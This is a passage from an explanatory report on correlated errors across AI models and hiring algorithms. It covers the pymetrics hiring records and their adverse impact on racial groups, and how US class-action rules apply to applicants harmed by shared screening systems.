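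Zinner's August 2026 working paper, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reports a similar drop. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA score was 0.498, while the median residual correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. Because these are different measures, the gap between them doesn't show how much difficulty explains. Only 4.18% of possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. When Zinner gave ten models 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between model families.

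A residual correlation near zero is also weaker evidence of independent errors than it looks, because researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model fails a question because of a shared blind spot, researchers will estimate that the question is very hard. More generally, when they estimate a separate difficulty for each question, the models' unexpected successes and failures on it roughly cancel out, so the average residual correlation must be close to zero whatever caused the failures.

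Jo and colleagues demonstrate this problem. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models appeared unrelated. The correlation emerged as they added models from other companies, because these could answer some questions that OpenAI's models could not. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any amount of agreement. They could not tell whether the HELM models are nearly independent or so alike that their similarity doesn't show in the data. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, they found clusters that matched the models' origins better than their strengths in particular subjects, and concluded that some monoculture exists there.

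Part of the dispute is about what counts as difficulty. Two models that both get a hard question wrong may not choose the same wrong answer. Jo and colleagues therefore give each answer option its own difficulty, so that a wrong option chosen by most models counts as tempting. But if an option is tempting only because the models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, this adjustment removes the correlation that a study of monoculture is meant to measure.

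A better test would measure difficulty without using the models under study. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The task was to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of nine models was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained 6.8% of this gap. A finer measure explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that something besides difficulty contributes to the gap, although the questions people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models.

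Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how well the open-weight models did. The average correlation between leading models' errors hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second dataset. But the open-weight models' errors correlated only 0.07 with those of the leading models, so they were a poor guide to what is hard for the leading models.

Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors, particularly when models are very accurate. Suppose two models independently err on 5% of two-option questions, and the key is wrong for 3% of them. When both models are right and the key is wrong, the test marks both wrong. The measured correlation is then 0.33, although the models' real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the key made little difference, but they checked this on the less accurate open-weight models,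 where mistakes in the key matter less.

Questions with numerical answers avoid part of the problem, because each error is either too high or too low. If a quantity is merely hard to estimate, independent guesses should fall on both sides of the correct value. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on 529 questions that require a rough numerical estimate. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After removing this tendency, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still between 0.60 and 0.69. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, too few to explain the result. Misleading questions could still cause every model to err in the same direction, and Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim to have identified the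 cause.

The evidence therefore indicates that models' errors overlap more than the difficulty of the cases explains, but it does not support a single figure for how much more. A person whom every model misjudges is just as badly off when the reason is that their case is hard, but the reason affects the remedy. If a case is hard for all current models, switching to another one will not help, but a human reader might.

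### Forecasts with known outcomes

Later events settle the answers to forecasting questions, so a test-setter can't get them wrong in advance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range from earlier research.

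The figure of 0.77 greatly overstates how far the models share mistakes of judgement. Both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, so bad luck counts against both. If every question were a fair coin toss, and two models forecast 50% with independent random noise of 15 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.92 even though their mistakes of judgement were unrelated.

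The direction of the errors is better evidence of correlation. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also much less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users. The models' average squared error was between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the users and 0.25 for always saying 50%. However, the models saw only each question's title and background, so some of what they shared was a lack of recent news.

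Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, people's forecasts moved towards those of the models, but they also moved towards the true outcome. Once Spiro allowed for this, the models had no detectable influence. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they may be less likely than most people to adopt a chatbot's answer.

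### Switching to another developer

In tests from 2026, using models from different developers reduced shared errors only a little, and in one test it made no difference. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

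| Test | Same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Both of Gorbett and colleagues' methods use probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With the first method, choosing models from different families cut the correlation by more than a quarter. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the second method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The reason lies in the earlier formula for joint error, which for two models with different error rates becomes

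P(both err) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If both models err 20% of the time, reducing *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family instead errs 25% of the time, the joint rate rises to 9.5%. A customer who chooses a less accurate model for the sake of variety can therefore easily end up no better off.

Someone who applies to many organisations needs to know how often all the models fail together, which can't be worked out from correlations between pairs of models. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer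 key would also count as a failure by every model.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model gets the same question wrong. When many models answer, at least one will often pick the right option by luck, even if none of them knows the answer. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without offering options, no model gave the right answer to 12.7% of them.

### Models that grade other models

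Developers and researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues simulated this on the leaderboard data by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

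Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Across all nine graders, models that resembled the grader got higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy, so a grader from another company is not necessarily neutral.

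Panels of graders are meant to solve this, but correlation limits what they add. If *n* graders have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

independent graders. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel did no better than its best member, and on two other datasets it did clearly worse. The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people's errors overlap too, but less.

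Researchers who ignore the overlap can draw the wrong conclusion from a panel's votes. Hossain and colleagues had ten graders compare the same 100 pairs of responses, then analyzed the results both as 1,000 independent votes and as 100 observations. In 28% of repeated samples, they found a statistically significant difference only when they treated the votes as independent.

### Simulated hiring

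Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 firms used the same model and job description, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got none. That share rose somewhat when firms picked only from the latest models, or only from one company's, but it stayed far below 75%.

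Using different models therefore prevented most of the systemic rejection that a single model would cause, but far more remained than if the models had chosen independently. The 20% rate measures shared outcomes, which may not all be errors, because some of the 60 résumés may have been a poor fit for the job.

In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of the 60 applicants. When all firms shared one model, the applicants who found work got jobs higher on their list of preferences, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. The applicants whom humans rated highest were less likely to be hired with a shared model than when firms used different models. Firms did best with the latest model from each AI company because these models were more accurate, even though they were more correlated than models picked at random. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of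 a job when firms shared one model, and multiplied it by seven when firms chose at random.

Some of the overlap in hiring decisions may come from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares ten models before and after this stage. Afterwards, their hiring decisions were much more correlated, and systemic rejection rose from 5.6% to 17.3% of applicants. Much of the new agreement probably came from the models giving similar weight to skills and college majors, which may be better judgement. But the post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction.

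Not all post-training has this effect. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training as graders, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Models' errors may also correlate because the models favour similar writing styles. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied models that screen cover letters written by other models. The screening models often all rewarded or all penalised the same features of style, regardless of the candidate's qualifications. An applicant's choice of writing tool could therefore count against them at several employers at once. The size of the effect differed considerably between screening models, so an employer can reduce it by choosing its model carefully.

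## What do the records of deployed systems show?

In the largest set of hiring-algorithm records that independent researchers have studied, people who applied for several jobs through one vendor were rejected from all of them more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Unlike the laboratory tests, hiring records don't include the correct decisions, so they can show repeated rejections but not whether any were mistakes.

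### The pymetrics records

pymetrics, the vendor of game-based assessments, gave Bommasani and colleagues the results of 4,197,168 applications. They came from 3,372,132 people, who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to finance. Each applicant had an anonymous ID, so the researchers could follow one person from employer to employer. pymetrics could remove confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings.

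Most of these people (84%) applied only once, so their records provide no evidence about repeated rejection. About 534,000 applied at least twice, 35,712 applied exactly four times, and only 522 applied exactly ten times.

### The independence baseline

Someone who applies only for very selective jobs may fail at all of them even if the decisions are unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared the observed rate of systemic rejection with an independence baseline, which assumes that each position kept its usual rejection rate but decided independently of the others. For a person who applied to *k* positions, the baseline is

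P(all *k* reject) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *sₖ*)

Here *s*₁ is the share of applicants whom the model recommended for the first position, *s*₂ the share for the second, and so on. The baseline for a group is the average of this figure over everyone who made *k* applications.

Suppose one position's model recommends 80% of applicants and another's recommends 30%. The baseline rate of rejection from both is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. If 20% of the people who apply to both are rejected from both, the excess is 6 percentage points. The baseline treats the two applications as if they came from different people, so the excess reflects whatever stays the same when one person applies to both. That includes the person's qualifications, so rejections can exceed the baseline even when employers' errors are unrelated.

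### Repeated rejection

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. As a rough comparison, independent decisions would have produced about 3% if every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Those are only about 21 people, so the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2.5% to 6%, but even 2.5% is far above what independent decisions would normally produce. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected from all their positions was higher than the baseline for independent decisions.

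Between four and ten applications, the rate of systemic rejection also fell by only about 14% with each extra application. If decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate, it would have fallen by 58% each time.

Employers' use of the same model explains little of this pattern, because few applicants were assessed by any of the 42 shared models at two different employers. More often, different models probably gave similar weight to the same stored results. Those results may have reflected a lasting trait that many models penalised, or just one bad session that counted against the applicant for 330 days. The published findings do not distinguish between these explanations.

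Two features of the records could also inflate the excess:

- People who find a job tend to stop applying. Suppose every decision were a coin toss and everyone stopped after their first success. Anyone who made a fourth application would already have failed three times, so half of this group would fail at all four, compared with a baseline of about 6%. The real effect would be weaker, because a recommendation from pymetrics did not guarantee a job.
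- The researchers counted positions, not employers. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so a person who applied for several jobs at one company may have met the same model each time. Repeated rejection by one company is less serious than rejection by several.

### A simulation without these problems

The researchers could check what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, because a pymetrics model always gives the same result for the same gameplay. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored gameplay through 495 models. Because of technical changes at the company, only 939 of the applicants received results.

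No one in the sample failed every model. The person with the fewest recommendations still got 52, or 11%. Identical models would have rejected about 42% of people every time, so the employers' choice of employees to train on did make the models' decisions differ. But even if 0.3% of all applicants, or roughly 10,000 people, would fail every model, a sample of 939 could contain none of them.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, and many of these jobs would be in the wrong country or occupation. The researchers therefore also simulated a more realistic search:

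1. They started with the models that had actually assessed a person, 1.23 on average.
2. They added every model that had assessed someone else who shared one of those models with the person. This raised the average to 145.
3. They drew a fixed number of models at random from this larger set and recorded how often all of them rejected the person.

The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% with 25 models, but only ten would have been needed if the models' decisions were independent. The researchers chose how many models to draw and drew each one only once, so neither a person's decision to stop applying nor repeated use of one model could cause this difference. The simulation is therefore better evidence than the raw records that the vendor's models tended to reject the same people.

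The 0.1% is an average over all applicants, and the rate is much higher for the least favoured. If ten of the 495 models were drawn at random, the person with 52 recommendations would fail all ten about a third of the time. With 25 models, this would happen about 6% of the time.

### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Rejections might exceed the baseline even in job markets where employers don't share a vendor. To check this, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one applicant in each pair given a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

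Kline and colleagues designed the experiment to measure discrimination, so they generally did not send the same résumé to many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as coming from the same person if they matched on 11 characteristics, including name, gender, whether the applicant was over 40 and membership of certain clubs. With résumés grouped this way, the baseline was good at predicting rejection at every job.

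| Applications per fictitious applicant | Number of applicants | Rejected everywhere: baseline | Rejected everywhere: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison supports this only weakly, because Kline and colleagues made the résumés about equally appealing. In the earlier example, two employers each misjudged 10% of applicants. When half the applicants were qualified, both employers rejected the same 41% of people, compared with a baseline of 25%. If all the applicants had been qualified, each employer would have rejected 10% and both would have rejected the same 1%, which equals the baseline. The employers' error rates are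 the same in both cases, but the excess disappears because the applicants no longer differ in quality.

Other differences support the same conclusion. Fictitious applicants don't stop applying when they succeed. Chance events after screening, such as another candidate accepting the job first, also affect whether an employer contacts someone, and they weaken any correlation. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening algorithms too. A fairer test would compare real applicants to employers that use different vendors with similar applicants to employers that all use the same vendor.

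### How pooled figures hide adverse impact

Adverse impact is a markedly lower selection rate for a protected group, such as a racial group. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 calls for attention if the difference is also statistically significant, which depends partly on the number of applicants. If a model recommends 45 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the difference is significant. If it recommends 18 of 40 Black applicants and 24 of 40 white applicants, the ratio is the same but the difference could easily be due to chance.

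pymetrics' researchers had earlier combined applicants to all positions and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data, but not when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to white rate, pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of group's applications sent to those positions |
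|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so the 10.6% refers to fewer than half of the 1,746 positions. They also corrected for the number of tests, since some positions would fail by chance. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, or around four of the 82. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

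If Black applicants to those 82 positions had been selected at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

Pooling results across jobs can hide such differences. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each kind of job, and white applicants pass 50% of the time for both. If Black applicants pass 65% of the time for warehouse jobs and 35% for finance jobs, both groups pass 50% of the time overall, although the Black pass rate for finance jobs is only 0.7 times the white rate.

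In the data, opposite patterns of that strength were rare, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution probably matters more, because pooling averages large gaps at some positions with small gaps at many others. The pooled rate also depends on where people apply. If Black applicants more often chose positions where nearly everyone passes, their overall pass rate could look acceptable even if they did worse than others at each position.

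Analyzing race and gender together revealed more affected applications. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications, and Black men 35.4% of theirs, to positions with adverse impact on their own group. Part of the increase may be statistical, because each group's rate is now compared with the highest of eight rates instead of four, and the highest rate tends to rise as groups are added.

pymetrics had tried to prevent this problem. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describe the company's claim that it checks each model against the 0.8 ratio before use and retrains models that fail. The auditors, whose work pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process imposed this constraint. A model can still pass on test data and fail on the people who actually apply, especially if the applicants to one position differ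 from those in the vendor's database. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, the owner of pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

Official audits may have the same weakness. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and the city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's example calculation appears to merge all of those data, so a vendor could pass even if many individual positions would not pass on their own.

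Adverse impact can be measured without knowing who was qualified, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination. An employer may be able to show that a test measures what the job requires, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. Many of the positions were also outside the United States, where the 0.8 ratio has no direct legal force. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues think their figures understate the problem. The figures probably do understate the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race perform differently from those who don't.

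The records cannot show that algorithms made hiring more biased than it would otherwise have been, because the study has no comparison with the same employers using other methods. Stanford HAI's summary nevertheless says that "these tools increase racial bias". In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, said that it contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games serves as a proxy for race, and that employers' existing staff, whose results trained the models, may not have been diverse. Employers also discriminate without a common vendor. Kline and colleagues estimated that at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment discriminated against distinctively Black names. That figure is a lower bound on any unequal treatment, so it is not directly comparable with the 10.6% at pymetrics.

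### Earlier evidence from commercial prediction services

Researchers can measure errors in deployed systems when they know the right answers. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an audit of nine commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services recognised spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. The audit ran 11 standard datasets through them each year from 2020 to 2022, so the services were in commercial use but the cases did not come from their customers.

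On every dataset, all three services for the task failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The last column below shows the rate expected under independence, which is the product of the three error rates.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong: observed | All three wrong: independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands, DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
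| Facial emotion, RAFDB | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Sentiment, WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Sentiment, SHOP | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The other two services on DIGIT both failed on more than half of the commands that the best one got wrong, so a customer could not have avoided most of those errors by switching to either.

Improvements to individual services did little to reduce the number of cases that every service got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI dataset fell by about 2.5 percentage points. Amazon's service corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three services had got wrong, but it made 78 new errors on texts that the other two already got wrong, so the number of joint failures did not change. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, cases that both other services got wrong made up 27%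 of the errors a service could have corrected, but only about 10% of its improvement.

Difficulty explains part of the overlap, as it does for language models. For one set of facial images, all three services failed more often when ten human annotators disagreed about the emotion. But the services also failed together on some images that nearly all the annotators agreed on. Toups and colleagues tried to reproduce the results by assuming that errors were independent but some cases were harder. To fit the data, about a quarter of the cases had to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as the average. They consider such values quite extreme, but they couldn't test whether shared data or components were responsible for the overlap because they knew too little about how the companies had built the services.

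They also examined 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than those of two prominent models, so replacing software with experts would not necessarily have made errors more independent. On images that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the models failed together about as often as they would have if their errors were independent, which suggests that much of the overlap came from difficult images.

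The overlap between the models' errors also differed by skin tone. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. The comparison included only two models and two doctors, so the result may not apply to other systems, but it shows that a second opinion from another model can be less useful for some groups of patients than for others.

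### Hiring with foundation models

There seem to be no comparable public field records for employers that screen with foundation models. Vendors have little reason to release them. pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing so. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

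The pymetrics results could understate the overlap in newer products, because products that send CVs to the same foundation model may vary less than pymetrics' separately trained models did. But applicants can rewrite a CV between applications, whereas they could not change their stored game results, so the results could also overstate it. The closest substitute for field data on newer products is still the simulated job market of Kim and colleagues.

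Newer software can also be inconsistent. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* (2026) describes tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. If each employer scores the CV afresh, this inconsistency gives borderline applicants extra chances, as separate lotteries would, but it doesn't help applicants whose scores vary but never reach the pass mark.

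Pagan and colleagues tested how applicants' writing tools affect screening. They had nine models screen applications that eleven other models had written, for ten jobs with fifty candidates each. In the worst combination of writing and screening model, about 1.8 of every 25 qualified candidates failed the screening only because of the mismatch between the two models.

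## When do US courts let people harmed by one system sue together?

US federal courts let people sue together when their claims share a question whose answer would help decide every claim. Records like those from pymetrics can show that one vendor's models tend to reject the same people. A court will also ask whether a particular practice caused the rejections, which is easier to show when every employer used the same model in the same way.

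### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021) governs class actions in federal courts. Every class must meet four conditions:

- Numerosity means that the class has too many members for each to join the suit by name. Courts often accept about 40, so applicants to large employers rarely have trouble here.
- Commonality means that the members share at least one question of law or fact.
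- Typicality means that the representatives' claims resemble everyone else's. An applicant whom a recruiter rejected after an interview could not easily represent people whom software rejected without one.
- Adequacy means that the representatives will protect the other members' interests. A conflict could arise if applicants who sued over the same vacancy each claimed that they would have got it.

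The remaining conditions depend on what the class wants. If the defendant has treated the whole class in the same way, Rule 23(b)(2) lets the court order it to change its conduct. Members who want damages usually need Rule 23(b)(3), which also requires that common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action be superior to other ways of resolving the dispute. To judge superiority, the court considers factors such as whether members would rather control their own suits and how hard the class action would be to manage. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025), which proposes changes to the rules, was reviewing the superiority condition in October 2025.

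Predominance is often the hardest condition to meet. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (Salib, 2022) gives the example of asbestos, where proving that it caused one member's cancer does little to show what caused another member's illness. In hiring, a court may be able to decide once whether a model puts older applicants at a disadvantage, but it must decide separately for each applicant whether they would otherwise have got the job. If a model wrongly rejected 100 people for one vacancy, at most one of them would otherwise have got the job and its salary.

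### What the Supreme Court accepts as statistical proof

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women alleged that Wal-Mart's local supervisors had discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Their expert compared men and women region by region and concluded that only discrimination could explain the gaps. The Supreme Court rejected the class 5–4 (SCOTUSblog, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, 2011). To sue together, the women needed a shared claim that a court could find true or false for all of them "in one stroke" (quoted in Blackman, *Instant Analysis*, 2011). The regional gaps did not explain why any particular supervisor had passed over any particular woman.

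The women argued that letting supervisors use their own judgement was itself a company policy. The Court replied that this was "a policy against having uniform employment practices", as quoted by Gibson Dunn (2011), the law firm that represented Wal-Mart. But the Court also said that many separate decisions could be connected by significant proof that the employer had a general policy of discrimination, or by a biased test that the employer used to evaluate everyone. A screening model is much closer to the biased test.

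Salib argues that the majority confused having a common question with being able to win on it. Whether Wal-Mart had a discriminatory company-wide policy was a question common to the whole class, even if the evidence for such a policy was weak. Under the decision, plaintiffs still need substantial evidence of a common practice before a court will certify the class. With software, much of that evidence is in the vendor's records.

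*Comcast v. Behrend* (2013) requires a damages model to measure only the harm from conduct for which the defendant may still be liable. Cable subscribers alleged that Comcast had raised prices by reducing competition in four ways, but only one of these theories remained in the case. The Supreme Court rejected the subscribers' statistical model because it estimated the overcharge from all four together.

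The same problem could arise in a suit against a hiring vendor. Suppose 30% of 10,000 older applicants passed a screening, compared with 50% of younger applicants with similar qualifications. At the younger applicants' rate, 2,000 more of the older applicants would have passed. If half of that gap came from a separate rule that employers had added themselves, a report attributing the whole gap to the vendor's model would overstate the model's effect.

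The Supreme Court let workers use an average to prove their hours in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Employees at a meat-processing plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not kept adequate records, so the workers' expert timed a sample of them, and the class used the average for everyone. The class won $2.9 million. The Court allowed the sample because each worker could have relied on it in an individual suit.

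OnLabor's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* explains that the workers already had a common practice to challenge, because they did similar work in one facility under one pay policy. They needed the average only to show how much time each had lost, whereas the Wal-Mart plaintiffs needed statistics to show that a common practice existed at all. Applicants who can identify a shared model are therefore in a better position than those who can show only a shared pattern of rejections.

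### The lighter test for collective actions

Federal age discrimination claims use a different procedure, borrowed from wage law. Members of a collective action must be "similarly situated", but they do not have to satisfy Rule 23. Many courts apply this test in two stages. First, the plaintiffs make a modest showing that one practice affected them all, often with little more than their complaint and some sworn statements. The court can then have notice sent to others who might join. After discovery, the defendant can ask the court to look at the evidence more closely and break up the group.

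*Mobley v. Workday* passed the first stage in May 2025. That decision allowed notice to go out but did not establish that Workday's software treated applicants alike or discriminated against anyone.

Some courts apply a stricter first test. In *Swales v. KLLM Transport* (2021), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi rejected the two-stage approach and told judges to examine whether workers are similar before authorising notice. The appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee requires a "strong likelihood" that the workers are similar (*Clark v. A&L Homecare*, 2023). The same evidence about shared software could therefore be enough for notice in California but not in Texas.

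### Correlated errors without a common question

A correlated error is a statistical fact about results. Commonality depends on what caused them, and neither one guarantees the other.

One employer's model might mark down long CVs while another's marks down gaps in employment. Older applicants more often have both, so the two models would reject many of the same people. These rejections would be correlated, but no single answer would advance all the applicants' claims, because a court would have to examine each model separately.

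Conversely, the models that pymetrics' clients shared explained little of the repeated rejection, but everyone assessed by one of those models could raise the same question about it. An applicant needs only one rejection to belong to a class based on that question.

The four degrees of sharing therefore provide quite different grounds for a suit. Applicants to employers that used the identical model have the best case, because they can all ask whether it relies on a feature that disadvantages older people. Other parts of their claims could still differ, because a model's effect on selection rates depends partly on who applies, and an employer may defend the model as a good measure of what one job requires even if it is a poor measure for another.

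When one vendor built a different model for each employer, the common question must be about something the models share. For pymetrics, this could be the twelve games, the training method or the check that was supposed to catch adverse impact. The applicants would need evidence that the shared element caused the harm. Of the 772 positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested for adverse impact on Black applicants, 690 showed none by their main test. A class of all Black applicants would therefore include many people whose own model had no demonstrated adverse impact. A subclass for each model would be more accurate, but 82 subclasses would be hard to manage.

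Applicants have an even weaker basis for suing together when different products sent their CVs to the same foundation model. A court could ask whether the model scores a CV lower when the graduation date suggests an older applicant. But one vendor may remove dates before sending the CV, and another may instruct the model to ignore them, so the answer would not help decide the claims of those vendors' applicants. Applicants would have a better chance of suing together if their claim were limited to one product with one set of instructions.

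Applicants to companies that built their models independently are in much the same position as the women at Wal-Mart, who could show a pattern across decisions that different people made separately. If the companies had agreed to use the same criteria, the applicants would have a common question, but their case would be about the agreement.

### Customer settings and human review

The same model can affect people differently. Suppose it gives every older applicant a score 0.1 lower than it should, their correct scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the pass mark is 0.5. Half of the older applicants would have failed anyway, and 40% pass despite the lower score. Only the 10% with correct scores between 0.5 and 0.6 fail because of the error. If another employer sets the pass mark at 0.3, the error instead fails the 10% with correct scores between 0.3 and 0.4.

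The common answer, that the model is wrong by 0.1, helps all the applicants show a faulty practice, but it does not show who missed out because of it. If the vendor kept the scores and pass marks, a simple calculation could identify those who did. Different settings therefore need not defeat predominance when good records exist.

Human review makes it harder for rejected applicants to sue together. If recruiters never see applicants below the pass mark, the software's result is final. But if they read every application and treat the score as advice, a rejected applicant must show that the score influenced the recruiter. That may require evidence about each employer, or even each recruiter. An applicant to a company that ignored the scores may have no claim over the model.

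Defence lawyers can use these differences to argue that there is no uniform policy to challenge, as Workday does in *Mobley*. On this view, the vendor supplies a tool, and each employer decides which features to switch on, where to set the pass mark and how much weight to give the result. The employers' choices then resemble those of Wal-Mart's supervisors.

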